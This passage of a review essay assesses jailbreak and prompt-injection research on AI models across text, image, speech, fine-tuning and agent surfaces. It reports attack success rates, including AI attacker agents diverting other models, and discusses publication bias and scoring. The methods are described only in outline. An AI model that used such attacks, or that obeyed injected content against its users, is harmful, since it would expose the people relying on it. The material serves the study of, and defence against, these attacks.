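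Kurakin and colleagues tested Google's models with another kind of attacker, 16 AI agents that shared notes while searching for text that would divert a model, with up to 320 attempts per scenario. Three older Gemini models never succeeded as attackers against Gemini 4 Argon within 150 attempts. When Argon attacked a copy of itself, it succeeded in 13 of 100 scenarios within 150 attempts and in 34 within 320. Against three leading open models, it succeeded in 99.

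Those tests ran with Google's protections outside the model switched off. In a smaller test with the protections on, a weaker attacker succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios, with up to 25 attempts at each. The study included no models from OpenAI or Anthropic, so it does not contradict the GPT-5.6 results. It shows that a model that resists every attack from one generation of attackers can still fail against the next.

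Limits enforced outside the model had received much less adaptive testing. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, a system of rules about which tool calls an agent may make. Progent cut the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written to get around it succeeded no more often, at 2.6%. The result is encouraging but preliminary, because the agent ran on a small open model and the researchers tried only one handwritten adaptive attack.

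### Three readings of the record

On one reading, the repeated failures show that safety results from one surface don't reliably predict results on the next. Developers tested their models in chat, then found different behaviour when the same models received pictures, took actions or read web pages. Results can also differ greatly between types of agent. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every injection in Anthropic's coding test, but some succeeded when it operated a desktop. Even within one surface, results can vary. In *PHANTOM* (2026), a collection of attacks on models that read images, success rates on Gemini 3.1 Pro ranged from under 1% to about 94%, depending on the method. A company that relied on a chat test, or on one image test, could badly misjudge the safety of its product.

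This reading is strongest for fine-tuning, tools and outside content, and weaker for images and speech. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (Ford, Van Doren and colleagues, 2026) used human judges to compare models' answers to 363 harmful scenarios, each in a typed version and an image version that used the same strategy. In English, attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5 11.6% of the time when typed and 10.9% with images, and against GPT-5 17.7% and 18.6% of the time. PHANTOM found that placing harmful text in images was the most effective kind of attack across its models, so some image methods work much better than others. But when the requests and wording are similar, results from typed attacks are a reasonable guide to how a leading model will respond to images.

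On a more optimistic reading, the gaps are ordinary engineering delays. Developers release a feature, researchers find its weaknesses, and developers extend their safeguards to cover it. There is good evidence for this reading. Plain screenshots stopped working as attacks on leading models, Anthropic's browser agents became much harder to hijack, and GPT-5.6 resisted attacks that had worked on its predecessors. When a safeguard was not ready, a company could restrict access, as OpenAI did with GPT-4 fine-tuning, or withdraw the service. Computer security works the same way, and few people think the steady supply of patches means software is impossible to defend.

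Progress against old attacks can hide a lack of progress against new ones. Ford and colleagues report that attack success fell in three of four model families from one generation to the next. For OpenAI's models, the reported rate fell from 19.2% to 14.7%, but the earlier figure covers only English and the later one also includes Spanish. In English alone, the rate fell only to about 18%. The success rate of typed attacks fell from 30.1% to 17.7%, while that of image attacks rose from 8.4% to 18.6%. Different raters may explain some of that change, but it doesn't look like steady improvement against both kinds of attack.

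The delays are also long. More than a year after the first covert fine-tuning attack, Egler and colleagues still considered their auditing agent not ready for use. Withdrawing a service closes a gap, but it also takes the feature away from honest customers.

The remaining reading is that text chat was never secure, so the new surfaces reopened nothing. As of late 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. *MUSE* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds support from tests of six models with 200 harmful goals. Typed requests without any jailbreak produced fully harmful answers 3.1% of the time. A typed attack that rewrote the request after each failure, up to ten times, raised the average to 75%. Other attacks switched between text, pictures, sound and video during a conversation. In 24 comparisons with the same attacks in text alone, switching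 never clearly helped, and in six it appeared to hurt.

An attacker who can already get an answer by typing has little reason to make a recording or a picture. This makes the reading persuasive for many image and speech attacks. However, MUSE only converted text into other media and did not test attacks that exploit a picture's pixels or a speaker's delivery.

This argument leaves out how much harder safeguards had made text attacks on the most dangerous subjects. An easy way around those safeguards reduces protection even if they were never perfect. The argument also doesn't apply to prompt injection, where the victim is a user who asked for nothing harmful, because text chat alone gave a stranger no way to read that user's email.

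All three readings are partly right, but about different cases. When a surface only presents the same request in another form, chat results are useful and wider training may be enough. But a developer needs separate tests, and probably separate limits, for a surface that gives someone a new capability.

### What gets tested and published

Successful attacks are more likely to be published than failed ones. A researcher who breaks a well-known model has a result that conferences and newspapers want, and perhaps a bounty, while one who fails may try something else. Suppose 20 teams test a change of medium that makes no difference, and each has a 5% chance of finding an effect by accident. The chance that at least one team finds an effect is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. If only the teams that find an effect publish, readers will see evidence of an effect that doesn't exist.

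Nobody knows how large this bias is. Some researchers publish negative results, including the failure of tuned images to transfer between models and the finding in MUSE that switching media did not help. Public competitions also help, because they count failed attempts as well as successful ones. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3%. Some attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

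Companies, by contrast, benefit from favourable results about their own products. Most of the newest figures come from the companies that built the models, and outsiders can rarely reproduce them. Kurakin and colleagues found that almost none of the published adaptive attackers could be rerun on new models, because their creators had withheld the code or the attacking model to prevent misuse. The only open one they found succeeded in 2 of 80 scenarios against an older Gemini model. Withholding attacks is sensible, but it means an alarming result from 2025 may continue to be cited without anyone checking whether it still holds.

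Differences in scoring can shift success rates by as much as the gaps researchers are trying to measure. In MUSE, a typed attack that became gradually more harmful over several turns produced fully harmful answers for 27% of goals on Gemini 3 Flash, or 83% if partly harmful answers were included. Ford and colleagues counted any answer that a rater considered even mildly harmful, so their rates can't be compared with the stricter MUSE figure. Success rates also depend on the number of turns. *Adaptive Adversaries*, by Jain, Hartmann and Li, tested attackers who change tactics over several rounds, and found success rates of only 0% to 1% when counting just the first round.

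Automated judges are another weakness. An attack can fool the judge instead of the model, so Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand.

Many studies also use models that are old, small or both. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, published in September 2026, chose its attacks by testing them on six models, including Vicuna, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. One attack's success rate ranged from 2% to 100% across the six. Attacks that ask the model to play a character did worse than direct requests on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, probably because newer safety training covers that trick.

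Results from small open models may not carry over to the best commercial ones. Dziemian and colleagues released 95 attacks that had worked on a Qwen model, none of which worked on any closed model in their competition. Tests on weak models can also understate the risk to stronger ones, since a weak model may resist an attack only because it doesn't understand the request.

Commercial models are also retired quickly. According to OpenAI's schedule, the original GPT-5, little more than a year old, shuts down on 11 December 2026, and the audio version of GPT-4o follows on 20 January 2027. Much of the public evidence about spoken attacks comes from versions of GPT-4o. Once those are gone, researchers won't be able to repeat the tests, and they will learn little from the results about the voice models people use unless someone repeats the comparisons on those models.
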